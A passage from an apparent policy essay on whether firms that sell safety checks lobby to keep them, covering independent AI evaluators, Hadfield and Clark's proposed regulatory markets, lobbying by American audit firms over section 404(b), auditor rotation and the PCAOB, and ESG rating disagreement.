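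People also move between developers and evaluators. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had left for METR, and that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI was married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, gives the example of Guidelight, an evaluation group whose chief executive once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Huo (2026) writes in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that many questions remain about the field's independence and the state of its science, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators.

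Evaluators have tried to answer these doubts with their own rules. In an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, says that developers should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Some of the Forum's competitors, such as consultancies that also sell to developers, might fail the condition on other business. The Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1 overlooks recent employment at a developer and pending job offers, and that it cannot stop an evaluator from worrying about future access.

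Personal ties give reason for suspicion, but they do not show that anyone softened a finding. Brundage and colleagues observe that many of the people qualified to audit frontier AI own shares in the developers, so excluding them all could leave too few auditors. They instead propose that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they examine, and that people who have recently left a developer work only on narrow technical tasks.

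A lenient auditor is a different problem from an outdated test, since an auditor can apply an excellent new test and still go easy on the client. But the dependence on clients that encourages leniency also makes entrenchment less likely in one respect. A firm with only six possible clients would hesitate to campaign publicly to keep a rule that all six wanted to abolish. It might say nothing, or let a trade body campaign on its behalf.

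### A market for private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) makes the fullest case for competition among private checkers. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the checkers' clients. The two argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed AI rules and cannot revise them fast enough. Industry standards bodies have the knowledge, but leaving the details to them lets unelected people decide questions of value, such as what counts as discrimination. Hadfield and Clark would have governments set the goals and private firms work out how to reach them.

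The government first states the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle. In the main example, the aim is high confidence that terrorists and other non-state groups cannot use a frontier model to help make biological toxins, even with the best known methods of bypassing its safeguards. The government also sets a date by which every developer must have a contract with a licensed testing firm.

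Firms then apply for licences. The government sets up a group of experts, who examine each firm's methods and judge whether they achieve the outcome. Several firms receive licences, and they may use quite different methods. A developer must hire one of them but can choose which and switch later. Besides testing, a licensed firm can impose requirements on its clients and, with the government's permission, fine them.

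The government continues to check the licensed firms. It may measure outcomes among a firm's clients, or try to break into the clients' systems to see what the firm missed, and it can suspend or revoke the licence of a firm that falls short. Since every firm must meet the same standard to keep its licence, Hadfield and Clark expect the firms to compete on cost and efficiency, and to invest in new methods to do so.

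They also describe a Chinese standard for generative AI that prescribes the method instead. It requires a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from that bank. This closely resembles the refusal test in the invented state. If such a test stopped predicting how models behave, officials would have to revise the standard. In a regulatory market, no law would name the test, so a firm could replace it without waiting for legislators. The firm might lose its licence if it kept using a test that no longer worked.

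Some assessors are already promoting new kinds of checks. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because a model can do harm inside the company before release and much of the risk depends on how the company monitors and controls it. Apollo called for evaluators to have the same access as employees and said it had taken steps to become such an evaluator. Seven weeks later, it signed its agreement with OpenAI. In a related market, the company behind AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, updates the standard every quarter.

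Apollo's position shows that assessors do not always defend familiar tests, but Apollo had little to lose by taking it. No law guaranteed it an income from testing final versions, and it stood to gain work from the new arrangement. It might respond differently to a proposal to abolish a test that the law required its clients to buy.

### When a client wants to keep the old test

If a legislator proposes to abolish a check, its providers will usually want to keep it and their clients will usually want it gone. But clients may want to keep an easy check if the proposal is to replace it with a harder one.

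Suppose a developer pays $60,000 a year for the refusal test and always passes. The proposed replacement costs $120,000 a year, and the developer thinks it has a one-in-twenty chance of failing, which would delay a release and cost it $20 million. The risk of delay adds $1 million a year to the expected cost, so the new test would leave the developer an expected $1.06 million a year worse off. The provider in the earlier example stood to lose $18 million over five years, or $3.6 million a year. Four such developers would together have more at stake than that provider.

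Who supports the old test therefore depends on what would take its place:

| Proposal | Developer that always passes the old test | Provider that could sell the new test at twice the price | Provider that could not sell the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish the test | In favour | Against | Against |
| Replace it with a harder, dearer test | Against | In favour | Against |

The first row assumes that the developer gets little commercial benefit from passing the test. If its customers value the certificate, the developer may want to keep the test too.

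One of Wei and colleagues' experts, a former congressional staffer, described a similar motive, though without reporting an actual case. Large companies may want the law to adopt practices they already follow, because they then avoid new compliance spending while their competitors have to catch up. Another expert thought that developers were not yet using rules to hold back competitors, because they had not yet turned their models into successful products, but that argument is weaker now than it was in early 2024.

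Developers will not all take the same side. A developer that expects to pass the harder test may support it if its competitors are likely to fail. The alliance to keep the old test should be strongest when every developer passes it easily, which is also when the public learns least from a pass. If the old test then survives, it will be hard to say whether the provider's lobbying or the developers' support saved it. The developers' greater wealth could in this case help the providers, although critics treat it as a limit on what providers can achieve.

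### Whether competition rewards better tests

In a regulatory market the developer still buys the testing, and it may prefer a tester that finds fewer faults. Suppose one model in five has a serious fault. A strict tester finds every fault, a lenient one finds a quarter of them, and both charge $100,000. Each fault found before release costs the developer $2 million in delay.

With the strict tester, the developer pays a $100,000 fee and has a 20% chance of a $2 million delay, for an expected cost of $500,000. With the lenient tester, the fee is the same but the chance of delay falls to 5%, for an expected cost of $200,000. The developer would choose the lenient tester even if the strict one worked for free, because the expected cost of delay with the strict tester would still be $400,000.

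The calculation so far ignores the 15% chance that the lenient tester misses a fault. If a missed fault would later cost the developer more than $2 million, for example in lawsuits or lost customers, the developer would do better with the strict tester. If the fault mostly harms other people, and they cannot make the developer pay, the lenient tester is still the better buy. Competition can therefore favor either kind of tester, depending on how much the developer has to pay for a missed fault.

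Hadfield and Clark recognise the danger that private regulators will neglect their task to win clients. Their answer is to license the regulators, and a tester that missed three-quarters of serious faults should lose its licence. They add that a government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and that competitors would have a reason to expose cheating. But they warn that the system fails if governments do not invest in oversight. Their examples are the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their errors, and Boeing's 737 MAX, where the aviation regulator had too little money to supervise the company properly.

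Oversight is also easier for some risks than for others. A government can compare regulators by counting road accidents among their clients, but it cannot wait for a series of biological attacks to learn which testing firm was careless. The experts in Hadfield and Clark's example would have to judge the firms' methods directly, and Hadfield and Clark expect the general principle to gain more specific requirements or measurements over time. Licensed firms would then build their businesses around those requirements and might resist changes to them. Using a market would move the problem from the statute to the licence conditions, which are probably easier to amend but could still become outdated.

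Hadfield and Clark say that two or three developers are too few to support several competing regulators, so their model may suit banks or employers that use AI better than it suits the makers of frontier models. But many small clients would find it harder than a few large ones to organise against the regulators. Five to ten regulators is close to the number at which they too would begin to have trouble organising. On the earlier figures for a joint lobbying campaign, each of five equal firms would lose more by withdrawing than it saved. Each of six would break even by withdrawing, and each of ten would do better to let the others pay.

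*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about competition. It recommends that a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, cover a few major AI developers against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. No competitor could undercut this insurer by offering easier inspections, and it would have to pay for at least some of the faults it missed. But developers would have no other insurer to turn to if its methods became outdated, and if they owned it, they would have some control over the body that inspects them.

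### Where the sides disagree

Six disagreements separate those who fear entrenchment, those who think the developers hold the power, and those who trust competition:

1. Do providers ask rule-makers to keep existing checks? Those who fear entrenchment expect them to do so once the law requires a check. Supporters of competition expect them to promote new tests, while critics of the developers expect them to avoid offending their clients.

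2. When providers and clients want different things, who wins? Critics of the developers expect the richer side to prevail. The theory of collective action suggests that providers have a chance when their clients are numerous and each has little at stake.

3. Do standards fall behind when the firms that sell the checks also write them? Sellers know the work and can revise a text quickly, but they also have an interest in the methods they already use.

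4. Who is responsible when an outdated check survives? It may be the provider that defended it, clients that pass it easily, officials who rely on it, or a legislature that never got round to removing it.

5. Is AI different from older industries? AI tests may go out of date too quickly for firms to build a business around any one of them. But the faster they do so, the more harm a rule can cause by fixing one in place.

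6. Can the design of a rule remove the incentive to defend an old check? Hadfield and Clark would specify outcomes instead of tests, and Brundage and colleagues would look for other ways to pay auditors. A sceptic would reply that providers will defend whatever the new rule makes profitable, including the conditions of their licences.

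## Do auditors lobby to keep their own work? Financial audit

Financial audit has a long public record of what assurance providers ask of rule-makers. American law has required listed companies to hire outside auditors since the 1930s, a few large firms do most of the audits, and regulators publish the letters they receive about proposed rules. The law already reserves these audits for licensed accountants, so auditors have little need to ask for that. The remaining requests to examine are those to keep a check, to extend it, or to lighten the oversight of auditors.

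The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, sets accounting standards for American companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, regulates listed companies and supervises the auditors' regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the Enron scandal. The four largest audit firms, the Big Four, are Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). They lobby individually and through a joint body, the Center for Audit Quality. The letterhead of a Center for Audit Quality (2010) submission to the SEC lists the heads of Deloitte, KPMG and PwC as board members, along with professors from Columbia and Harvard.

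### Letters about accounting standards

The most thorough study of auditors' lobbying concerns the standards that FASB writes. Auditors check a company's accounts against these standards, which are not themselves checks that auditors sell. Their wording affects how difficult and risky the work is. If a standard lets managers estimate a value, the auditor may have to argue with them about the estimate and later defend it in court. A standard that requires a verifiable figure is safer for the auditor, but managers may dislike it because it leaves them less choice.

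*Auditor Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (Allen, Ramanna and Roychowdhury, 2014) examines 865 letters that the largest audit firms sent to FASB about 149 draft standards between 1973 and 2006, a period in which the number of such firms fell from eight to four. The paper considers three possible motives for the firms' lobbying: to reduce their risk of lawsuits and penalties, to please clients who prefer flexible standards, or to support FASB's own plans in the hope of getting their way on other matters.

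To separate these motives, they measured how prominently each letter complained that a draft would make accounts less reliable. A computer program extracted every sentence containing a word such as "reliable" or "reliability", and a research assistant read the sentences to identify these complaints. Complaints nearer the start of a letter scored higher. Only 98 letters contained such a complaint.

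Some drafts would have made accounts less reliable, and an auditor with no selfish motive would have said so. Two other assistants therefore independently judged 127 of the drafts, on which the firms had sent 737 letters. The assistants had more than 30 years of combined experience in accounting and finance and did not know the purpose of the study. If auditors were responding only to the content of the drafts, their complaints should have matched the assistants' judgements about equally well in every period.

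The match varied with the auditors' legal risk. When the assistants thought a draft would reduce reliability, auditors complained more prominently if the previous year had brought more lawsuits against large audit firms or more SEC enforcement. A rise of one standard deviation in lawsuits went with a rise of about 1.6 standard deviations in the prominence of complaints, and the same rise in enforcement went with about 1.9. Changes in the law had a similar effect. Complaints were least prominent up to 1982, while auditors were generally liable for negligence only to those they had contracts with. They became more prominent after courts in 1983 let other foreseeable readers of the accounts sue, less prominent after new limits on liability in the 1990s, and more prominent again after Sarbanes-Oxley.

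The researchers found no sign that auditors lobbied for the flexibility their clients wanted. They tested motive by how closely complaints matched the assistants' judgements. The match did not vary significantly with clients' demand for flexibility, which the researchers estimated from features such as size, growth prospects and volatile share prices. Nor was it significantly different for standards covering a single industry, where an auditor with many clients in that industry had most reason to help them. Complaints were less prominent overall when estimated demand for flexibility was high. The match was closer on drafts that attracted many letters, and so presumably mattered most to companies. The measures of what clients wanted are indirect, because reading tens of thousands of client letters would have cost too much. Allen and colleagues warn that their results do not establish causes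 and that it would be premature to rule out client influence.

One result suggests that auditors do not defend reliability on principle. They complained more overall about drafts that extended the use of current-value estimates, which can be hard to verify, but their complaints matched the assistants' judgements less closely on these drafts than on others. The researchers interpret the weaker match as a sign that auditors supported one of FASB's main projects. It also fits the legal explanation, because the auditing rules made managers responsible for the estimates and so limited auditors' legal exposure.

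This evidence counts against the expectation that audit firms will stay silent to avoid offending their clients. It also roughly matches Abbott and colleagues' prediction that inspectors prefer requirements that are easy to verify. But the firms were not asking FASB to keep an old check. Of the four kinds of request, theirs was closest to a request for lighter oversight, because a verifiable standard reduces the auditor's liability without changing the law on who can sue.

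It is harder to establish whether the letters changed anything. *The Big-4's influence on rules-based accounting standards* (Lysak, 2020) compared the drafts and final versions of 63 standards. When the Big Four's letters were long and used more uncertain language, the final standard tended to contain more detailed rules than the draft. Lysak considers this consistent with influence, and with auditors giving more weight to reducing their own legal risk than to clients' preferences for less rigid standards. But a confusing draft could produce the same pattern, because it would attract long, uncertain letters and also need more detail before FASB could adopt it.

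### The fight over changing auditors

In 2011 the PCAOB asked for views on whether companies should have to change their audit firm regularly, which would have affected the audit firms much more directly. It did this through a concept release, a paper that sets out an idea before any formal proposal. Of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index, 175 had employed the same audit firm for at least 25 years as of 2010. The board's chairman, James Doty, argued that auditors could not be sceptical without being independent.

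According to *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections* (Winn 2014), Senator Lee Metcalf's 1977 study of the profession had already named a compulsory change of auditors as one way to keep firms from identifying with the companies they audited. A commission set up by the accountants' institute recommended that firms change the partner in charge instead, and the profession adopted that rule for itself in 1978. Sarbanes-Oxley tightened the rule and made it law. A lead partner now has to leave a client after five years, but the firm can keep the client indefinitely.

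*Audit Firm Perspective on Audit Firm Rotation and Enhancing Independence* examines the letters that 15 American audit firms sent in reply in 2011. Eight of the firms were large enough for the PCAOB to inspect every year. The firms opposed rotation for much the same reasons. Most of the alternatives they proposed would have changed the rules for clients rather than auditors, by strengthening the audit committee, the part of a company's board that hires the auditor and supervises its work.

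The PCAOB usually received 20 to 40 letters on a proposal. This time it received at least 620, most of them negative, according to The Fiscal Times' *4 Big Auditors Spend Millions to Lobby Congress*, which carries a Reuters analysis. Many companies also objected, since changing auditors would disrupt their work and require their staff to explain the business to a new team. Because auditors and their clients both opposed the proposal, it is difficult to say how much either contributed to the result.

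Reuters found that the Big Four spent $9.4 million on lobbying Congress and federal agencies in 2011, more than in any other year since 2002. Deloitte spent $3 million, PwC $2.7 million, Ernst & Young $2.2 million and KPMG $1.5 million. The disclosures do not show how much of this went to lobbying on rotation, and some of the lobbying concerned the firms' consulting work for the government. The total was small for firms with more than $100 billion in combined worldwide revenue. Drug and medical-products companies spent $237 million on lobbying the same year.

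The firms also had political support. Spencer Bachus, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, had received $370,000 from people in the industry during his career, more than any other House member then serving. He opposed rotation and threatened to take away the PCAOB's authority to require it. An aide said the donations had nothing to do with his position and that Bachus was concerned about the costs. In July 2013 the House passed a bill to forbid the PCAOB from imposing rotation. The Senate never passed it, but the board had abandoned the idea by early 2014.

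The European Union's 2014 audit rules, by contrast, require banks, insurers and listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years. Member states may allow 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if it appoints two firms to audit it jointly. The European Commission first proposed a limit of six years, so opponents won a longer limit but could not prevent compulsory rotation. The same four firms dominate the auditing of large companies in both Europe and the United States, so their opposition alone cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

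In this dispute the firms asked for lighter oversight, or at least no heavier oversight. The number of audits would have stayed the same, because a company that left one firm would have had to hire another. A firm's losses would have come from bidding more often, learning unfamiliar businesses and giving up some of its most profitable clients. All four firms would have borne these costs, but each would also have gained clients from the others.

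The firms may also have been right about rotation. Winn reports that most studies have found no link between a long relationship with an audit firm and poorer audits. In her own experiment, experienced auditors divided their time among clients, and those who expected to hand over a client the next year planned to put less effort into it. They also planned more time on documentation and less on reviewing the accounts. The decline in effort disappeared when the auditors expected a PCAOB inspection. The experiment tested a change of partner, not of firm, but an audit firm in its last year with a client might behave similarly. If so, inspections may provide some of the fresh scrutiny that rotation was supposed to bring, at least for the audits that inspectors are likely to choose.

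### The audit of internal controls

The dispute over section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley is a better test of whether auditors ask rule-makers to keep checks. Section 404(a) requires a company's managers to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, which are the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as requiring two people to approve each large payment. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to examine the controls too and publish an opinion on them. An exemption from 404(b) saves the company money and takes work from its auditor.

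Larger listed companies began to comply in 2004. The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with a public float, the value of their shares in outside investors' hands, below $75 million. Since then, Congress and the SEC have considered several further exemptions:

| Date | Proposed exemption from 404(b) | Were the companies already complying? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | Companies with a public float below $75 million | No | Congress enacted it in the Dodd-Frank Act |
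| 2012 | Many newly listed companies, for up to five years | No | Congress enacted it in the JOBS Act |
| 2012–14 | Bills to exempt hundreds of established companies | Yes | Congress did not enact them |
| 2020 | Companies with revenue below $100 million and a public float below $700 million | Many were | The SEC adopted it |
| 2026 | Companies with a public float below $2 billion, and all newly listed companies for five years | Many are | Undecided in November 2026 |

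The profession opposed the first exemption from the start. When a House committee approved it in November 2009, the Center for Audit Quality wrote to the committee's leaders to oppose any further delay for smaller companies, as Hamilton (2009) reported. In February 2010 the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy, whose members license accountants, told senators that small companies had to correct their published accounts more often, partly because their controls were lax. NASBA (2010) acknowledged that cost was the main argument for the exemption. The Center and two investor groups countered in a joint letter, which CFA Institute (2010) published, that changes to the rules had already cut compliance costs by about 30%.

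Congress still enacted the exemption, and nearly 6,000 companies benefited. The Dodd-Frank Act also ordered the SEC to study whether to reduce the burden on companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million. Audit firms wrote that the cost of auditing controls had fallen sharply, according to Hamilton (2011), and the Center warned that exempting another group could confuse investors. In April 2011 the SEC's staff recommended keeping the requirement for these companies, and the Center's director was "pleased", according to the Center for Audit Quality's *CAQ Reacts to SEC’s SOX Section 404(b) Study* (2011).

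The success did not last. The Center cited the study in a letter to Congress that November, but the JOBS Act of April 2012 exempted most new listings for up to five years. Its supporters wanted to make it cheaper for young companies to go public. Charles Schumer, a Democrat, sponsored one of the Senate bills behind it. Reuters had found that 156 employees of the Big Four gave his campaign about $170,000 in 2010, mostly in concentrated bursts. Whatever the donors hoped for, his bill could reduce their firms' revenue.

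Three months after the JOBS Act became law, the Center and the Council of Institutional Investors jointly opposed a bill to exempt more companies. Their letter, Center for Audit Quality (2012), distinguished the companies that Congress had already exempted, which had never had to comply, from those the new bill would free, which had been complying since 2004. By that distinction, the profession was asking to extend the check when it argued about the smallest companies and new listings, which the 2002 law had meant to cover. But in defending the requirement for companies with floats above $75 million, first during the SEC's study in 2010 and 2011 and again in this letter, it was asking to keep a check that clients were already buying. Center for Audit Quality (2014), a letter to the House, repeated that request and again relied on government studies.

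Congress did not exempt companies that were already complying, but the SEC's 2020 rule exempted many of them, mostly companies with little revenue, such as small drug developers. The auditors lost in 2010, 2012 and 2020, and kept the requirement for established companies for some years in between. The theory of collective action would predict a better record for the auditors, because a few large firms faced thousands of clients that each had only a modest sum at stake. But small companies did not need to organise on their own, because members of both parties already wanted to help them raise money, and job creation was an easier cause to campaign for than internal controls.

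The Consumer Federation of America (2012) joined auditors and investor groups in opposing the JOBS Act's exemption. It argued that adding adequate controls after five years would cost a company more than building them in from the beginning. Yandle might have called the federation the Baptist of the alliance, because it had no audits to sell. Its support is some evidence that the auditors' case rested on more than self-interest.

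### Whether the check was worth keeping

The evidence that 404(b) worked is reasonably good, although it does not settle whether the benefits exceed the costs. The SEC's 2011 study found that companies without an audit of their controls tended to have significantly more serious weaknesses in those controls and more corrections to their accounts, according to a summary by its then chair, Mary Schapiro, cited in Center for Audit Quality (2011). The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found in 2013 that exempt companies corrected their accounts at a higher rate than others. But exempt companies are smaller and often have fewer accountants, so some of the difference would probably remain even if they all had the audit.

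Trends over time are no clearer. In support of the check, RSM (2026), an audit firm that mainly serves mid-sized companies, told the SEC that corrections to accounts fell by 60% between 2006 and 2009, and in 2025 reached one of their lowest levels in two decades. But Congress and the SEC exempted thousands of companies from the check between 2009 and 2025, and corrections did not return to their former level. The figures are also consistent with the view that many of those companies did not need the check.

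No organization without a stake in 404(b) appears to have found that it no longer measures the quality of a company's controls. Its critics argue mainly that it costs small companies too much. It is therefore not an outdated check in the sense used here, and the auditors' campaign to keep it is not an example of entrenchment. The campaign shows that a profession will defend a profitable check, but we don't know whether the same firms would have fought as hard for a useless one.

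Auditors have more to lose from the 2026 proposal. The SEC, whose chairman wants more companies to list their shares, would raise the threshold for its most demanding requirements from $700 million in public float to $2 billion. Mondaq (2026) reports that about 81% of listed companies would then have lighter duties, up from 65% now. A speech in favour of the proposal, published by Mondo Visione, points out that these companies account for only 6.5% of the market's public float and could expect lower audit fees. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026), the SEC estimates that about 60% of the companies now subject to 404(b) would no longer need the audit.

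The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, supports simpler filer categories in its *Comment Letter to the SEC on Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) but says the exemptions go too far. It rejects exempting all newly listed companies for five years, regardless of size. It suggests clearer guidance, more attention to the largest risks and simpler requirements, which would make the audit cheaper while preserving it. It also makes the newer argument that companies need independent checks on their controls more than before because they increasingly use AI and other complex technology to prepare their accounts.

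RSM accepts that the SEC could raise the threshold in line with inflation, but defends the audit itself. It argues that the exemption would save clients less than they expect, because auditors often have to test controls anyway to form an opinion on the accounts. By the same reasoning, investors would lose less than they fear, since much of the testing would continue. They would still lose the published opinion on the controls, and auditors could stop testing controls they did not rely on.

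RSM also asks the SEC to find out whether firms might stop offering these audits if too few companies had to buy them. The remaining clients would then have fewer providers to choose from, and fewer accountants would gain experience with controls. This may well be true, but it is an argument for requiring some companies to buy the audits partly to keep them available to others. A provider could make the same argument for almost any compulsory test, even one that no longer worked.

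The state boards took a more flexible position than in 2010. NASBA (2026) questioned the broad exemption but also suggested substitutes for an audit of the controls. A company's audit committee could certify that it had supervised the managers' assessment, or a public team like the PCAOB's inspectors could review the assessments of riskier companies. An organisation that only wanted to preserve auditors' fees would have little reason to propose either.

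Both sides have continued to argue their case. The SEC's docket, *Comments on Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (2026), lists letters from investor groups, stock exchanges, law firms, a venture capital firm, and Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen, who asked the agency to reconsider. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, argues that Congress meant the earlier exemptions to be a temporary route to full regulation, and that the proposal would make them the permanent norm for most companies. The agency was still logging meetings about the proposal in November.

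However, auditors do not lobby to keep all of their work. Also in 2026, the SEC proposed to let companies report their results twice a year instead of every quarter. Auditors review the quarterly accounts, so the change would probably cost them some fees. Yet the Center for Audit Quality (2026) says auditors are ready to work under whatever system regulators choose. *Comment letter analyses* (C. Aubrey Smith Center, 2026), which counted the letters the SEC had received by 22 May, found that every accounting firm in its sample of substantive letters supported the change, some with reservations. A quarterly review is much less work than an audit of internal controls, and the firms may have thought it unwise to oppose clients over so little. They may also consider the reviews less valuable.

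### The regulator of the auditors

Audit firms view outside checks differently when they are the ones being checked. Before 2002 the profession largely supervised itself. Firms reviewed one another every three years and did not publish the results. John Coates, a former general counsel of the SEC, told a House subcommittee in 2025 that the overseers of that period were "largely toothless", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shadow SEC Statement No. 5* (2025). Sarbanes-Oxley gave the PCAOB power to write auditing standards, inspect firms and fine them, and funded it through a levy on listed companies. Every year the PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it must publish a report on each inspection.

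The board has often used these powers cautiously. The American Prospect's *Corporate Self-Oversight* (2024), an opinion article by a critic of the industry, cites a count by the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Between 2003 and 2019 the PCAOB's inspectors found 808 seriously defective audits by the Big Four, but the board brought only 18 enforcement cases against the firms and their staff. It fined the firms $6.5 million, though the group estimates it could have fined them $1.6 billion.

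The article offers several explanations. The law reserves two seats on the board for accountants, who have usually come from the Big Four, and some of the staff inspect their former employers. Others may hope to work for the firms later, since young accountants can use a spell as an inspector to advance toward a partnership. Regulators also fear that a severe penalty could destroy one of the four firms, as a criminal indictment helped to destroy Arthur Andersen, and leave large companies with only three auditors to choose from. This last explanation would apply even to inspectors with no ties to the industry, because it follows from the small number of firms.

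Appointments have nevertheless made a difference. Under Erica Williams, who became chair in November 2021, the board brought 42 public enforcement actions in its first year, twice as many as the year before, and in 2023 it imposed more than $20 million in penalties. It also proposed that auditors do more to identify and report companies' breaches of the law. The industry opposed this proposal more strongly than any of the board's other plans.

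In 2025 a House committee voted 30 to 22, along party lines, to abolish the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and transfer its work to the SEC, as CFO Brew's *House Republicans advance measure to eliminate PCAOB* (2025) reported. The provision became part of that year's large budget bill, which the Senate could pass with a simple majority as long as every part of it concerned the budget, a requirement known as the Byrd Rule. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that the PCAOB provision did not meet this requirement, and the Senate removed it (*Saved by the Byrd Rule*, 2025, from TXCPA, the Texas accountants' society).

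The AICPA, the profession's main institute, took no side on whether the PCAOB should survive. Its chief executive praised healthy oversight and rigorous inspections and offered to assist policymakers, in a statement that OSCPA's *Draft Language Released for Measure to Defund Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2025) reproduces. The statement was much more reserved than the years of letters defending 404(b). Williams publicly opposed the plan, and several former board members, including Doty, opposed it in a letter that Thomson Reuters' *Former board members speak out against legislative effort to eliminate PCAOB* (2025) describes.

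The institute had reasons to be reserved. Abolition would have moved the inspections to the SEC, and auditors could not know in advance whether it would be stricter or more lenient. Open support for abolition would also have looked bad for a profession that tells investors they need independent checks. And the firms could seek lighter oversight with less risk by asking the existing board to change its rules.

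Audit firms have been pushing to loosen the rules on their own work. In 2024 the PCAOB adopted a new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work. By September 2025 firms were supporting a delay and asking for more flexibility in how they police themselves, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Grappling With Trio of Governance Rules Seek US Delay* (2025). After the SEC had replaced most of the board's members, the board questioned whether all the costs of the standard were necessary (PCAOB, 2026). It then proposed to drop several requirements, including one that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, as Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports. That requirement resembled 404(b), but it applied outside evaluation to the audit firms' controls instead of their clients'.

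Firms have also asked for a different kind of inspection. RSM told the board in May 2026 that inspectors should focus on whether auditors showed sound judgement in critical areas, instead of on "documentation formalities", according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). Many firms support a plan to organise inspections around the systems they use to ensure quality. Focusing on judgement could improve inspections, and investors similarly asked the board to focus on the highest risks. But focusing on judgement could also lead to fewer adverse findings, because it is easier to prove that a document is missing than that an experienced partner judged badly.

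The share of audits with adverse findings has fallen sharply. The PCAOB inspected Big Four audits in 2022 and 2023 and found that in 26% of them, the firm had not obtained enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure was 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young it fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% and then 5%. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer for the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the latest improvement is real. He calculates that the 2025 figure would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued.

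Kramer suspects that the new board, or the SEC, removed findings that inspectors had proposed, though he says he is speculating. The SEC has cut the board's budget and replaced all but one of its members, and a law firm has told audit firms that there has never been a better time to challenge findings. The board dated all four of the previous year's reports the same day, but this time it dated them over nine weeks, with Ernst & Young's last. The board's new chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work for Ernst & Young. None of this proves that anyone intervened, and the firms had already been improving for two years before the new board arrived.

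Kramer puts the odds that chance alone explains the overall drop in 2025 at 1 in 14,000. This assumes the board chose comparable audits in both years. As Winn notes, it picks audits for their risk rather than at random, so a change in selection could produce a drop even if neither the auditors nor the inspectors had changed their standards. The PCAOB published a staff study in 2025 to explain that year's improvement, but it has published none for the much larger improvement since.

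Sarbanes-Oxley keeps the inspection process confidential, so the board could not release the draft reports even if they would clear up the matter. But the audit firms may discuss the inspection findings with their clients' audit committees. Kramer suggests that the committees ask what changed between the draft and final findings, and why. They could also request the inspectors' comments on any findings that the board dropped, the firm's responses, and any letters in which the firm challenged a finding. He thinks Congress could ask the firms and their regulators the same questions.

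## Do the checkers win when their clients want fewer rules? ESG ratings and sustainability reports

American auditors lost three of the disputes over the audit of internal controls, but large listed companies still have to buy it. The European Union has cut back a newer requirement further. In 2026 it exempted about 85% of the companies that would have had to publish a sustainability report and pay an outside firm to verify it. The accounting profession had asked lawmakers to keep more of these companies covered, while the main European business associations had asked for cuts.

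A sustainability report describes how a company affects people and the environment, and how social and environmental issues may affect the company. Verifying these reports is a different business from ESG rating, which means scoring companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Verifiers and raters have different customers and want different things from rule-makers.

### Two trades and their customers

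The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which governs ESG raters, distinguishes between ratings that investors buy to choose investments and ratings that companies buy to learn about their own risks. The large raters sell mostly to investors, so a company with a poor score cannot take its fees elsewhere and has less power over its rater than over its auditor.

EU law does not oblige investors to buy ESG ratings, so raters have no such requirement to defend. A common method would be a bigger threat to them, because if every rater had to score companies in the same way, they could compete on little except price. Sustainability reports give raters free data but also make it easier for investors to manage without a rater.

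Companies pay the firms that verify their sustainability reports. These firms earn more from this work when the law covers more companies or requires more thorough checks. They therefore have a strong reason to ask rule-makers to extend the duty to report, though their clients have strong reason to oppose this.

### Why ESG ratings disagree

In 2019 Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared the scores of five prominent ESG raters and found an average correlation of 0.61, according to the MIT Sloan School of Management. A correlation of 1 would mean that two raters' scores rose and fell together exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated. Credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's have a correlation of 0.99. The published version of the study added a sixth rater and put the average at 0.54. A correlation of 0.54 means that one rater's scores account for only about 29% of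 the variation in another's.

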